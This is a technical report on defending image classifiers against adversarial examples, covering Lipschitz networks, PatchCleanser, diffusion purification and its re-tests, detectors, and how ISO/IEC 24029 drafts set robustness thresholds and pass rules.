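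BRONet limits how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, a limit known as a Lipschitz bound. If no layer stretches distances, the list of class scores moves no farther than the input does. The list has to move at least m/√2 to close a gap of m between two scores, so a top score that leads every other by 0.8 certifies an L2 radius of 0.57. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass.

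Smoothing is still more accurate on CIFAR-10, with 63.8% at a budget of 0.5 without extra data, compared with 42.5% for the Lipschitz network BRONet at 0.42. Lipschitz networks are better suited to a product that must certify thousands of pictures a second. Their main weakness has been poor accuracy on large data sets. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to billions of weights and to ImageNet, with separate networks for L2 budgets of 36/255 and 1, although some of its comparisons cover only 400 of the 1,000 classes.

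Deterministic methods require access to the weights, and the network must be built from layers that the verifier supports. They also need special training for good results, so they suit a developer who designs a model from the start. As with smoothing, the guarantee does not cover changes beyond the budget.

### Patches

A patch attack can change the pixels in one region of a picture by any amount but leaves the rest untouched. The attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object, which makes the threat more realistic than a faint change to every pixel. A region of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, each of which can vary over its full range, so the L2 norm of the change can reach 55. This is more than a hundred times the radius in the best smoothing results, so none of the certificates described so far apply.

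*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence that hides parts of the picture and compares the classifier's predictions. It assumes an attacker who can place one square patch anywhere in the picture, with any content, and who knows the classifier and the defence completely. The defender does not know where the patch is but must know its maximum size.

The defence first needs a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Trying every position would take about 40,000 masks for a region of 24 by 24 pixels. PatchCleanser instead uses larger masks in fewer positions. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step s between positions and the mask width m are

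s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. If a patch starts at pixel 32, the first mask still covers it, and if it starts at 33, the second does. The same positions down the other side give 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

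The defence then labels the picture in up to two rounds:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and run the classifier on each masked picture. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority's. Keep this mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and run the classifier again. If all these answers agree, return that label.
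3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

For example, a patch on a picture of a dog might make the classifier answer "cat". Most masks miss the patch, so the classifier still answers "cat", but one covers it and the answer becomes "dog". Adding any second mask to this one leaves the answer as "dog", so the defence returns "dog". Another mask might cover only part of the patch and lead the classifier to answer "fox". Adding a second mask that covers the whole patch changes that answer to "dog", so the defence discards "fox".

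### Why agreement proves the label

To certify a picture, the tester takes the unaltered version and runs the classifier on it with each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks applied. If the classifier gives the right label in all 666 runs, no patch of the permitted size can make the defence return a wrong label.

The proof uses the fact that covering the patch makes the attacked picture identical to the unaltered one under the same masks. The defence has three ways to return a label, and none can produce a wrong one:

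- All first-round answers agree on a wrong label. This is impossible, because one mask covers the patch and its answer is right.
- A wrong minority label passes the second round. This is also impossible, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority label remains at the end. In that case the mask that covers the patch gave the right label as a minority answer. All its second-round answers are right too, so the defence would have returned the right label earlier.

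This argument does not depend on the attacker's knowledge or computing power, so the tester does not need to design an adaptive attack for patches within the threat model.

However, agreement alone proves nothing about an unlabelled picture, because the theorem starts from an unaltered picture with a known label. A product in use receives pictures without labels, and some may already be altered. The certified accuracy predicts how many similar pictures will withstand a patch, but not which ones. *MRCert* (2026) points out that PatchCleanser cannot issue certificates for pictures that already contain a patch, and proposes a masking defence that can. On ImageNet, it certifies 8.2% and 3.5% more of these pictures than an earlier voting method at the two patch sizes tested, and its clean accuracy is about 10% higher.

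Smoothing does not have this limitation. If an incoming picture has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies within that radius and gets the same label. The certificate therefore shows that such an attack did not change the label, even though the product never receives the original.

### Accuracy by patch size

The best version of PatchCleanser used 36 masks and ViT, a transformer network for images. Without a defence, the same network scores 84.8% on ImageNet.

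| Patch, as a share of the picture | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% (32 × 32 pixels) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 × 64 pixels) | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | above 80% | 20.5% |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point for patches covering up to 3% of the picture, far less than smoothing or adversarial training does. The best earlier certified defence reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. It relied on networks that process small areas of the picture separately, which limits accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of pictures against a 2.4% patch.

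The results depend heavily on the patch being a single square. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, they needed masks of six shapes, and certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. A developer should overestimate the patch's size, because too large an estimate hardly affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually. If the estimate is too small, there may be no mask that covers the patch, and the guarantee is void. The guarantee also excludes faint changes across the whole picture, because no mask can remove them.

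With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, because each mask has to be larger when there are fewer of them. These times are for ordinary pictures, which mostly need only the first round or a few extra checks. A picture that causes many disagreements can require all 666 runs, so an attacker may be able to slow the product down without changing its answers. A product with a fixed response time needs enough computing power to handle that case.

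### Classifiers that tolerate masks

PatchCleanser's proof holds for any classifier because it doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, but certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier handles masked pictures. A picture is certified only if the classifier is right on all 666 masked versions. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong answer, only about half of the pictures would pass. Real errors tend to occur together on difficult pictures, so the loss is smaller, but the classifier still needs to be very reliable on masked pictures for many to be certified.

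Developers can train a network to handle masked images with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training pictures. *CertMask* (2025), a successor to PatchCleanser, fine-tuned its networks this way, following PatchCleanser's recipe.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) compares ordinary training with training on masked pictures, using German traffic signs and a patch of 2.4%. Training on masked pictures raised the share of pictures that PatchCleanser certified from 1.7% to 53.5% for one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for another, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. Signs may be especially sensitive to masks, since hiding one digit can remove the only difference between two speed limits.

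Without training on masked pictures, the defence slightly lowered accuracy against actual adversarial patches, from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. With that training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%. The attacks targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who knew the defence might reduce accuracy further, but not below the certified figure on the tested pictures. The experiment covered 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures, with one training run per setting and only digital patches.

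A buyer who cannot retrain a model can put PatchCleanser in front of it, since the defence only needs to send the model pictures and read its labels. The buyer should first run the 666-mask check on a few hundred labelled pictures from the product's own camera. If only a few per cent pass, as with the ordinary traffic-sign networks, the buyer needs a supplier who will train the model on masked pictures.

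## Cleaning or rejecting suspicious inputs

PatchCleanser works in front of a finished model but does not stop faint changes across the whole picture. To counter those, a buyer can try cleaning every input before it reaches the model, or rejecting inputs that look altered. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so a company can use either one even if it can access a supplier's model only through an interface. Cleaning could also protect against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, argue that a cleaning step not designed for any particular attack can defend against unforeseen ones.

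### JPEG compression and other simple filters

The cleaning steps that need the least computation are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression converts each block of eight by eight pixels into frequencies and rounds them, the finest details most coarsely, which removes many small changes. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues call both promising, although they tested neither, and warn that such operations can remove information the model needs.

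Squeezing can magnify an attack. Suppose the defence reduces 256 colour levels to eight, so that all values from 96 to 127 become the same. A change from 105 to 113 then disappears, but a change from 120 to 128 crosses into the next group and becomes a jump of 32 levels in the model's input. An attacker who can change each value by up to eight levels can do this to nearly half of the 256 possible values.

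Rounding leaves no useful gradient, but this hardly hinders an attacker who knows about it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that JPEG compression, mean filters and Gaussian filters output nearly the same image they are given. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which can compute gradients as if these steps left the image unchanged, therefore works well against them. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get past JPEG compression in 2018.

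### How DiffPure cleans a picture

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, changes the picture far more than a filter does. It uses a diffusion model in three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise: x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from this noisy picture. At each small step, it removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
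3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

The time t sets the amount of noise, from 0 for the untouched picture to 1 for pure noise, and α falls as t rises. Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. The picture's values then shrink to 95%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 41 of the 255 levels. An attacker's change of eight levels shrinks only to 7.6, but the noise is about five times as large. Denoised smoothing starts the same way, but DiffPure classifies a single cleaned copy, so it has no guarantee.

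Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean pictures steadily closer together. They also bound the distance between the cleaned picture x̂ and the original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t. The last two terms describe the damage from noise, which is why t cannot be too large. The first term stays the same however much noise the defence adds, so the bound does not show that cleaning removes any of the attack. That question needs an experiment.

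In one test, raising t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Raising t further lowers robust accuracy too, because the added noise destroys the features that identify the object. The best t ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 for the three kinds of attack tested on CIFAR-10, so a developer needs some idea of the attack's strength even though this defence is meant to be general.

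Nie and colleagues reported that two classifiers protected by DiffPure had robust accuracies of 70.6% and 71.3% against L∞ changes of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack on 512 images. The first was 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.9% to 44.4%. If these figures had held up, anyone could have outperformed the adversarial training of the time by putting DiffPure in front of a model they had bought.

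### What the first test got wrong

A white-box attacker must calculate a gradient through about a hundred runs of a large network, with new random numbers in each. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Nie and colleagues addressed memory use with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every intermediate result. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

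Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran PGD against DiffPure with two kinds of gradient. Accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method, and 46.8% when they passed the gradient directly through a cleaning process with fewer steps. Error in the adjoint gradient had therefore inflated the measured accuracy by more than 27 points.

AutoAttack was also the wrong choice, because even with the better gradients it left 63.6% accuracy, while PGD with averaging over random draws left 46.8%. BPDA was weaker still, leaving 81.5%, because the diffusion model's output differs too much from its input for BPDA's approximation to work. For GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that steers the cleaned picture towards the incoming one, accuracy fell from the reported 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with direct gradients. Accuracy for DISCO, a cleaning network that does not use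 diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, avoided the approximation with gradient checkpointing, which stores the picture at each step and recalculates the rest when the backward pass needs it. With 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step, they measured 45.8%. Doubling the draws or the steps made little difference, which suggested the attack had reached its limit. Two other groups then lowered the figure further by looking at how a test should score a defence that gives random answers.

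| Re-test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | one cleaned copy | 70.6–71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | one cleaned copy | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | one cleaned copy | 45.8% |
| *DiffHammer*, 2024 | average of ten copies | 42.5% |
| *DiffHammer*, 2024 | all ten copies right | 22.7% |
| *DiffBreak*, 2024 | majority vote of ten | 38.3–39.5% |
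| *DiffBreak*, 2024 | all ten copies right | 10.2–17.2% |

The tests used 256 or 512 pictures and not always the same classifier, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

### One picture, ten answers

DiffPure may classify an attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it errs one time in ten, an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, therefore cleaned and classified each attacked picture ten times. On average, 42.5% of the answers were right, but only 22.7% of the pictures got the right label every time. DiffPure also makes random errors on unaltered pictures, so the baseline for that 22.7% is 76.6%, the share of unaltered pictures that got the right label all ten times. On those pictures, 91.0% of single answers were right.

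Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier checkpointing programs. In some, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. When the attacks used corrected gradients, the model classified 17.2% of pictures correctly on all ten runs against AutoAttack, and 10.2% against a corrected version of DiffHammer. They also tried to improve the defence by taking a majority vote over ten cleaned copies of each picture, which gave a robust accuracy of 39.5% against AutoAttack and 38.3% against the corrected DiffHammer.

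The two groups disagree about why earlier attacks were weak. Wang and colleagues argue that different runs of the purifier have different weaknesses, which makes the average gradient a poor guide, so their attack concentrates on runs that share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues reply that accurate gradients are enough, because an attacker can steer the diffusion model itself into producing pictures the classifier gets wrong. Their results favour this simpler explanation. On DiffPure, the selective attack beat the plain attack by only three pictures out of 256. On GDMP it did clearly worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy under a majority vote, while the plain attack left 16.8%.

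Their test of MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, shows how much a software setting can affect measured robustness. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance, so its gradient requires second derivatives, which the standard software omits unless the tester requests them. Its designers had reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but when the test included these derivatives, a majority vote of 128 copies got 25.8%.

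*Keep It Real* (2025), which mainly studies purifiers that use compression, also ran a limited test of a diffusion purifier and met the same problem. An attack that took its gradients from a U-Net, a separate image network, did no more harm than random noise. A second attack succeeded but took two days on two A100 processors. It reduced accuracy to 28.1% on average over the later steps, or 19.9% after allowing for the classifier's own accuracy of 70.7%.

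### Changes that survive the noise

Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure outside the usual budget. Their low-frequency attack passes the picture through adjustable smoothing filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together. The resulting broad shifts in shading survive the purifier's noise, which easily masks changes to single pixels. They limited the attack using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, with a threshold earlier work had found imperceptible.

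With a majority vote, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Accuracy was 0.8% with DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. These results undermine the claim that a purifier protects against unforeseen attacks. They do not replace the figures for 8/255, because the attacker had a different budget.

### The supporters' replies

Li and colleagues accept the lower figure for DiffPure and attribute it to the diffusion model, which was trained to generate pictures, not to remove attacks. Their alternative, ADBM, fine-tunes the model to turn a noisy attacked picture back into the clean original. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points on average, with similar clean accuracy. The fine-tuning needs adversarial samples, so the defence is less independent of particular attacks.

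They also argue that purifiers do much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar types of attack, and that most real attackers lack white-box access. Adversarial training is indeed weak against unfamiliar attacks. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a network trained against L∞ changes kept 49.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but 4.8% under small spatial distortions. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% in the same comparison, but those scores came from the flawed test and are probably too high. The argument about access is weaker, because attackers can prepare samples on a copy of the defence.

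Newer papers use better tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers and uses 200-step PGD with 20 draws. *TARO* (2026) confirms that a newer version of DiffPure falls to 0.0% under the low-frequency attack, and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust, though so far only its designers have tested that purifier.

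A purifier can also be combined with an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues reported gains from this, but Wang and colleagues found mostly losses. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy alone. Adding DiffPure reduced this under the strongest attacks to 51.8% on average, and to 35.2% when all ten runs had to be correct. A developer who already has a robust model should therefore test it with and without the purifier before accepting the extra computation.

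For L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best-supported estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy is now about 40%, based on an average of 42.5% for single answers and 38% to 39% for a vote of ten. If the attacker can try ten times and needs only one success, accuracy falls to between 10% and 17%. Adversarial training reaches 73.7% against changes of the same size. In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues still used DiffPure's old figure of 71.29% as a baseline for their own method.

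### Detectors

A detector flags inputs that look altered, and the product then refuses to answer. One simple design, which Brink and colleagues describe, runs the classifier on the original picture and on a squeezed copy, and flags the input if the predictions differ. Other designs check for unusual statistics in the pixels or inside the network.

Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), tested ten proposed detectors and bypassed all of them. An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the loss and search for an image that the model misclassifies and the detector does not flag. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. The properties that the designers thought identified adversarial samples in general were specific to the attacks they had tried. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and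 Text* reports that a stronger attack later broke feature squeezing too.

Detection seems easier than robust classification, since a detector doesn't have to find the right label. Tramèr, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), proved that the two tasks are nearly equivalent if computing time is unlimited. Suppose a model with a detector handles a certain share of pictures perfectly at a budget of eight levels. For each of these pictures, it accepts the unaltered version and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every version within eight levels. Anyone could then build a classifier without a reject option that is robust for the same pictures at four levels:

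1. Take the incoming picture, which an attacker may have changed by up to four levels.
2. Search all pictures within four levels of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that picture.

The search always finds an accepted picture, because the unaltered original is within four levels of the incoming picture and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is also within four levels of the incoming picture, so it is within eight levels of the original. By assumption, the model labels every accepted picture in that range correctly, so the answer is right. The same reasoning works for any budget ε and any norm, and gives a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

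Nobody could run this classifier, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine settings within four levels of its current value, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast, strong detector, even if every strong classifier is too slow to use. In practice, the proof is useful for checking claims. If a detector protected 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 16/255, as claimed, it would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above the record. Before accepting such a claim, a tester should check whether the detector was evaluated only against a weak attack.

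### Scoring rejected inputs

Most inputs to most products are legitimate, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 pictures a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate pictures. Each day, it would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

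| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate pictures | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one rejected picture in a hundred is an attack. Having a person check each rejected picture for 30 seconds would take 84 hours of work a day. The detector makes the right decision on 99.0% of all pictures, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* repeats Carlini and Wagner's advice to report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately, which here are 95% and 1%.

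It makes sense to set the false-alarm rate first, based on how many rejections the business can handle. If reviewers can look at about 500 pictures a day, the rate can be at most 0.05%, and the tester should measure detection at the alarm threshold that produces that rate. The 95% detection rate has to be measured against an adaptive attack. Even then, if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

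The classifier's own errors complicate the score. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pictures through a model with a detector, before and after an attack.

| Result | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right label | 930 | 500 |
| Accepted, wrong label | 40 | 150 |
| Rejected | 30 | 350 |

Robust accuracy is 50%, because the model answered only 500 of the 1,000 attacked pictures correctly. From the same test, a supplier could also correctly quote 76.9%, the share of accepted pictures that the model answered correctly, or 85%, the share of all attacked pictures that it either answered correctly or rejected. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a rejection. A service that screens uploaded photographs can hold a rejected picture for an hour, so its operator may care mostly about the 15% of attacked pictures that got a wrong answer. A car that rejects a stop sign still has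 to decide whether to brake. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may be satisfied with causing rejections.

If a requirement counts rejecting an attacked picture as a success, a model could pass by rejecting every picture. The requirement therefore also needs a pass mark for clean accuracy, 93% in this example, with rejected legitimate pictures counted as errors.

### Before putting a purifier or detector in front of a model

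A diffusion purifier needs a generative model trained on the kind of picture the product handles. A model trained on everyday photographs may repaint a detail that matters in an X-ray or a technical drawing. Nie and colleagues also found that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and therefore can't defend against colour changes. Purification damages written text especially easily. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. A purifier that first resized pictures to 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy by 41.5 points in one test. Another variant, which took a vote over 20 copies, lowered it by 5.9 points. A requirement has to fix both the resolution and the number of votes, because they are part of the defence.

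The product must also tolerate delay. Nie and colleagues say DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks, and a vote of ten multiplies the work by ten. Li and colleagues found a faster setting, using a sampler that adds no fresh randomness. With one reverse step instead of a hundred, it had 91.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy, compared with 90.5% and 45.8% for the original. Cutting the original sampler to five steps lowered clean accuracy to 68.8%.

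Random defences need repeated runs in testing as well as in use. Wang and colleagues advise running each attacked picture at least as many times as an attacker could submit it. For a login system that locks an account after ten failures, that number is ten. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter or an anonymous upload page may set no limit. A score for ten attempts is then a poor measure of the risk.

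A detector needs somewhere to send the inputs it rejects, such as a human reviewer, a second sensor or a request for a new picture. The developer should base the capacity of this fallback on the expected number of false alarms, and decide what the product does when the queue is full. If the product then accepts every input, an attacker can fill the queue with suspicious pictures and then send the real attack.

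## How technical standards set a robustness test

Several standards bodies have published or drafted documents on testing the robustness of neural networks, so a developer does not have to invent a test procedure for a detector, a purifier or a retrained model. A contract can refer to these documents, and a law can give legal weight to a standard, as the EU AI Act does for European standards written to support it. The documents are more useful for deciding when to test and what to record than for designing the attack, so the developer still has to choose the perturbation budget, the attacks and the pass marks.

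The fullest treatment is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1 (2021) gives an overview, Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, and a draft of Part 3 (8 December 2025) covers statistical methods, including attack tests.

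Part 3 is not yet a standard. The Greek standards body took comments on the ISO/IEC draft from 2 February to 27 March 2026, and the Serbian institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project gives 28 April as the close of voting. ISO still listed the document as under development in June 2026. The text can change, and its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard. A contract that uses the draft should include the relevant wording, or at least give the draft's date.

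### Statistics, proofs and judgement

ISO/IEC's Part 1 defines robustness as the ability of an AI system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". It divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property over a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, for example in field trials.

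An adaptive attack is partly statistical and partly empirical. Anyone can recalculate the robust accuracy from the saved adversarial samples, but finding good samples takes expert judgement. Part 1 advises using statistical and empirical methods together because subjective assessments are hard to reproduce.

Part 1 also sets out a workflow in which the tester states the robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the outcome, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the tester goes back to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible when the test was badly designed, but a developer whose model has failed could also use it to change the measure until the model passes. A contract can prevent this by letting the developer change the model after a failed test but not the pass marks.

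Part 1 is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. It describes adversarial samples as exposing built-in errors that are not simple to fix, and notes that defences help only to a degree. Five years later, the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255 is about 74%, which supports this.

ISO/IEC's Part 2, published on 31 July 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. Part 1 lists one such property, the maximum stable space, which is the region around an input within which the model's answer stays the same. For the three-feature classifier in the first section, the label flips when every feature moves by 0.147, so a verifier could prove stability for any smaller step. Part 1 lists solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation as techniques for such proofs. Interval bounds are the simplest form of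 abstract interpretation.

Before starting a proof with a formal method, the developer must state exactly how the system should respond to a change. In a statistical test, the developer can leave this partly implicit in the choice of test data. This makes statistical tests easier to set up, but it also makes mistakes in the setup more likely.

### Duties from inception to retirement

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft of Part 3 uses both, so a developer who claims to have followed it needs to know which provisions are requirements.

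| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and their metrics; set thresholds and justify them | Describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations formally |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set new thresholds for newly found risks | |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its own threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the test data independent of the training data |
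| Deployment | | Check that new hardware or software does not breach the thresholds |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and test again with the same thresholds | |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests; document how the model and its use have changed | Use data that represent current use |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment for the designers of the next system |

In the draft, the first step of an assessment is to name the perturbations. However, the draft only recommends describing their intensity formally, which is the closest it comes to a perturbation budget. A developer could arguably meet the requirements at inception with a loose objective such as "resistance to small adversarial changes".

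The rule on thresholds is stricter and is probably the most valuable part of the draft for a buyer. The developer must set the thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. If they set none at inception, they must do so during design, taking a baseline evaluation into account. But a developer who has already measured 31% failures under the final test's attack could set the limit at 33% and be sure of passing. The baseline is safer if it comes from clean images or a different model.

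Testing each part of the domain separately can reveal weak spots that an overall average would hide. Suppose a traffic-sign model is tested on 1,000 attacked images, 50 of which show stop signs, and it classifies 10 of the stop signs and 690 of the other images correctly. Its robust accuracy is 70% overall but only 20% for stop signs, which may be the signs an attacker cares about most. Under the draft, stop signs could have their own threshold if the developer justifies the split.

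The requirement to test combinations matters because an attacker can choose when to attack. A model may pass separate tests for dim light and a small adversarial change but fail when the two occur together.

Deployment can change a model that has already passed. For example, a company may round the weights from 32 bits to 8 so that the model fits on a camera's chip. The draft recommends checking for such changes, and the check must allow for how the new arithmetic affects each operation and for any reordering of the calculations. Rounding inside the network can also mask gradients, which complicates an attack test. If the rounded model appears more robust than the original, the tester should try adversarial samples prepared on the original before accepting the result.

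After release, the developer must keep testing with fresh data and the same thresholds, as often as the risk assessment requires. If the model continues to learn, the developer must assess it on both the old and the new data. These duties address changes in the product's inputs but do not explicitly cover attacks invented after release, which can lower a model's robust accuracy even when its inputs and weights stay the same.

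DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 71% to about 40% because testers found better ways to calculate the gradient. Repeating the original test would presumably have given 71% again. A requirement should therefore specify that when a new attack on the same kind of defence appears, the defence is tested again with that attack included.

### A maximum drop and a maximum failure rate

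The draft of Part 3 has two decision rules that a tester could apply to an attack. Under the drop rule, the tester calculates the difference between performance in expected and unexpected conditions. Under the failure-rate rule, the tester runs a robustness test on each input and calculates the percentage that fail. Under both rules, the system counts as robust if the figure is below a threshold set beforehand.

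The drop rule follows from defining robustness as maintaining performance, but a model with low clean accuracy can pass it more easily. Suppose the limit is a drop of 20 percentage points. The model in the first section, here called A, has 94% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, so it drops by 24 points and fails. Model B has 80% clean accuracy and 62% robust accuracy, so it drops by 18 points and passes. Yet out of 1,000 images, B gets 140 fewer right than A without an attacker and 80 fewer with one.

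The table applies both rules to these models and to two others, taking a failure to mean a wrong answer under attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop below 20 points? | Failures below 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 70% | No (24) | Yes (30%) |
| B | 80% | 62% | Yes (18) | No (38%) |
| A, made worse on clean images | 89% | 70% | Yes (19) | Yes (30%) |
| One label for every image, ten equal classes | 10% | 10% | Yes (0) | No (90%) |

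The third row shows how a developer could exploit the drop rule. Model A gets 940 clean images right, but it gets 240 of them wrong under attack. If the developer made it get 50 of those 240 wrong even without an attack, clean accuracy would fall to 89% and robust accuracy would stay at 70%. The model would then pass with no benefit to anyone who uses it.

Adding a minimum clean accuracy prevents the worst abuses of the rule but doesn't fully fix it. With a minimum of 92% and the same limit on the drop, a model with 92% clean and 73% robust accuracy passes with a 19-point drop. A model with 98% clean and 77% robust accuracy fails because it drops by 21 points, even though it is more accurate in both conditions.

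Setting minimums for both clean accuracy and robust accuracy avoids this problem. Any model that is at least as accurate in both conditions as a passing model will also pass. The drop in accuracy is a poor pass mark, but it is still worth reporting because it shows how much of a model's error is due to the attack.

The failure-rate rule sets a minimum robust accuracy if a failure means a wrong answer and the tester counts all the test images. A failure rate below 35% is then the same as a robust accuracy above 65%. But several of the draft's examples define failure as a change in the output. One test for text models swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the answer changes. Such tests need no labels, but a model can pass them by giving the same wrong answer before and after the change to the input.

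Defined this way, the failure-rate rule has the same fault as the drop rule. The attack changes A's answer on at least 24% of the images and B's on at least 18%. With a limit of 20%, A fails, and B can pass only if the attack changes its answer on fewer than one in ten of the images B already gets wrong. The model that gives every image the same label has no failures, so it passes.

The draft is unclear about which rule applies to adversarial samples. It gives adversarial testing as an example of the drop rule, but it also classes adversarial robustness as robustness within the system's intended domain, where it says the failure-rate approach can be especially useful. A developer could therefore follow the draft and choose whichever rule favours their model, and that choice determines whether A or B passes.

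The wording of the threshold can also decide whether a model passes. The draft requires a failure rate lower than the threshold, so a model with a failure rate of exactly 30% doesn't meet a limit of 30%, though it would meet a requirement for "at least 70% robust accuracy".

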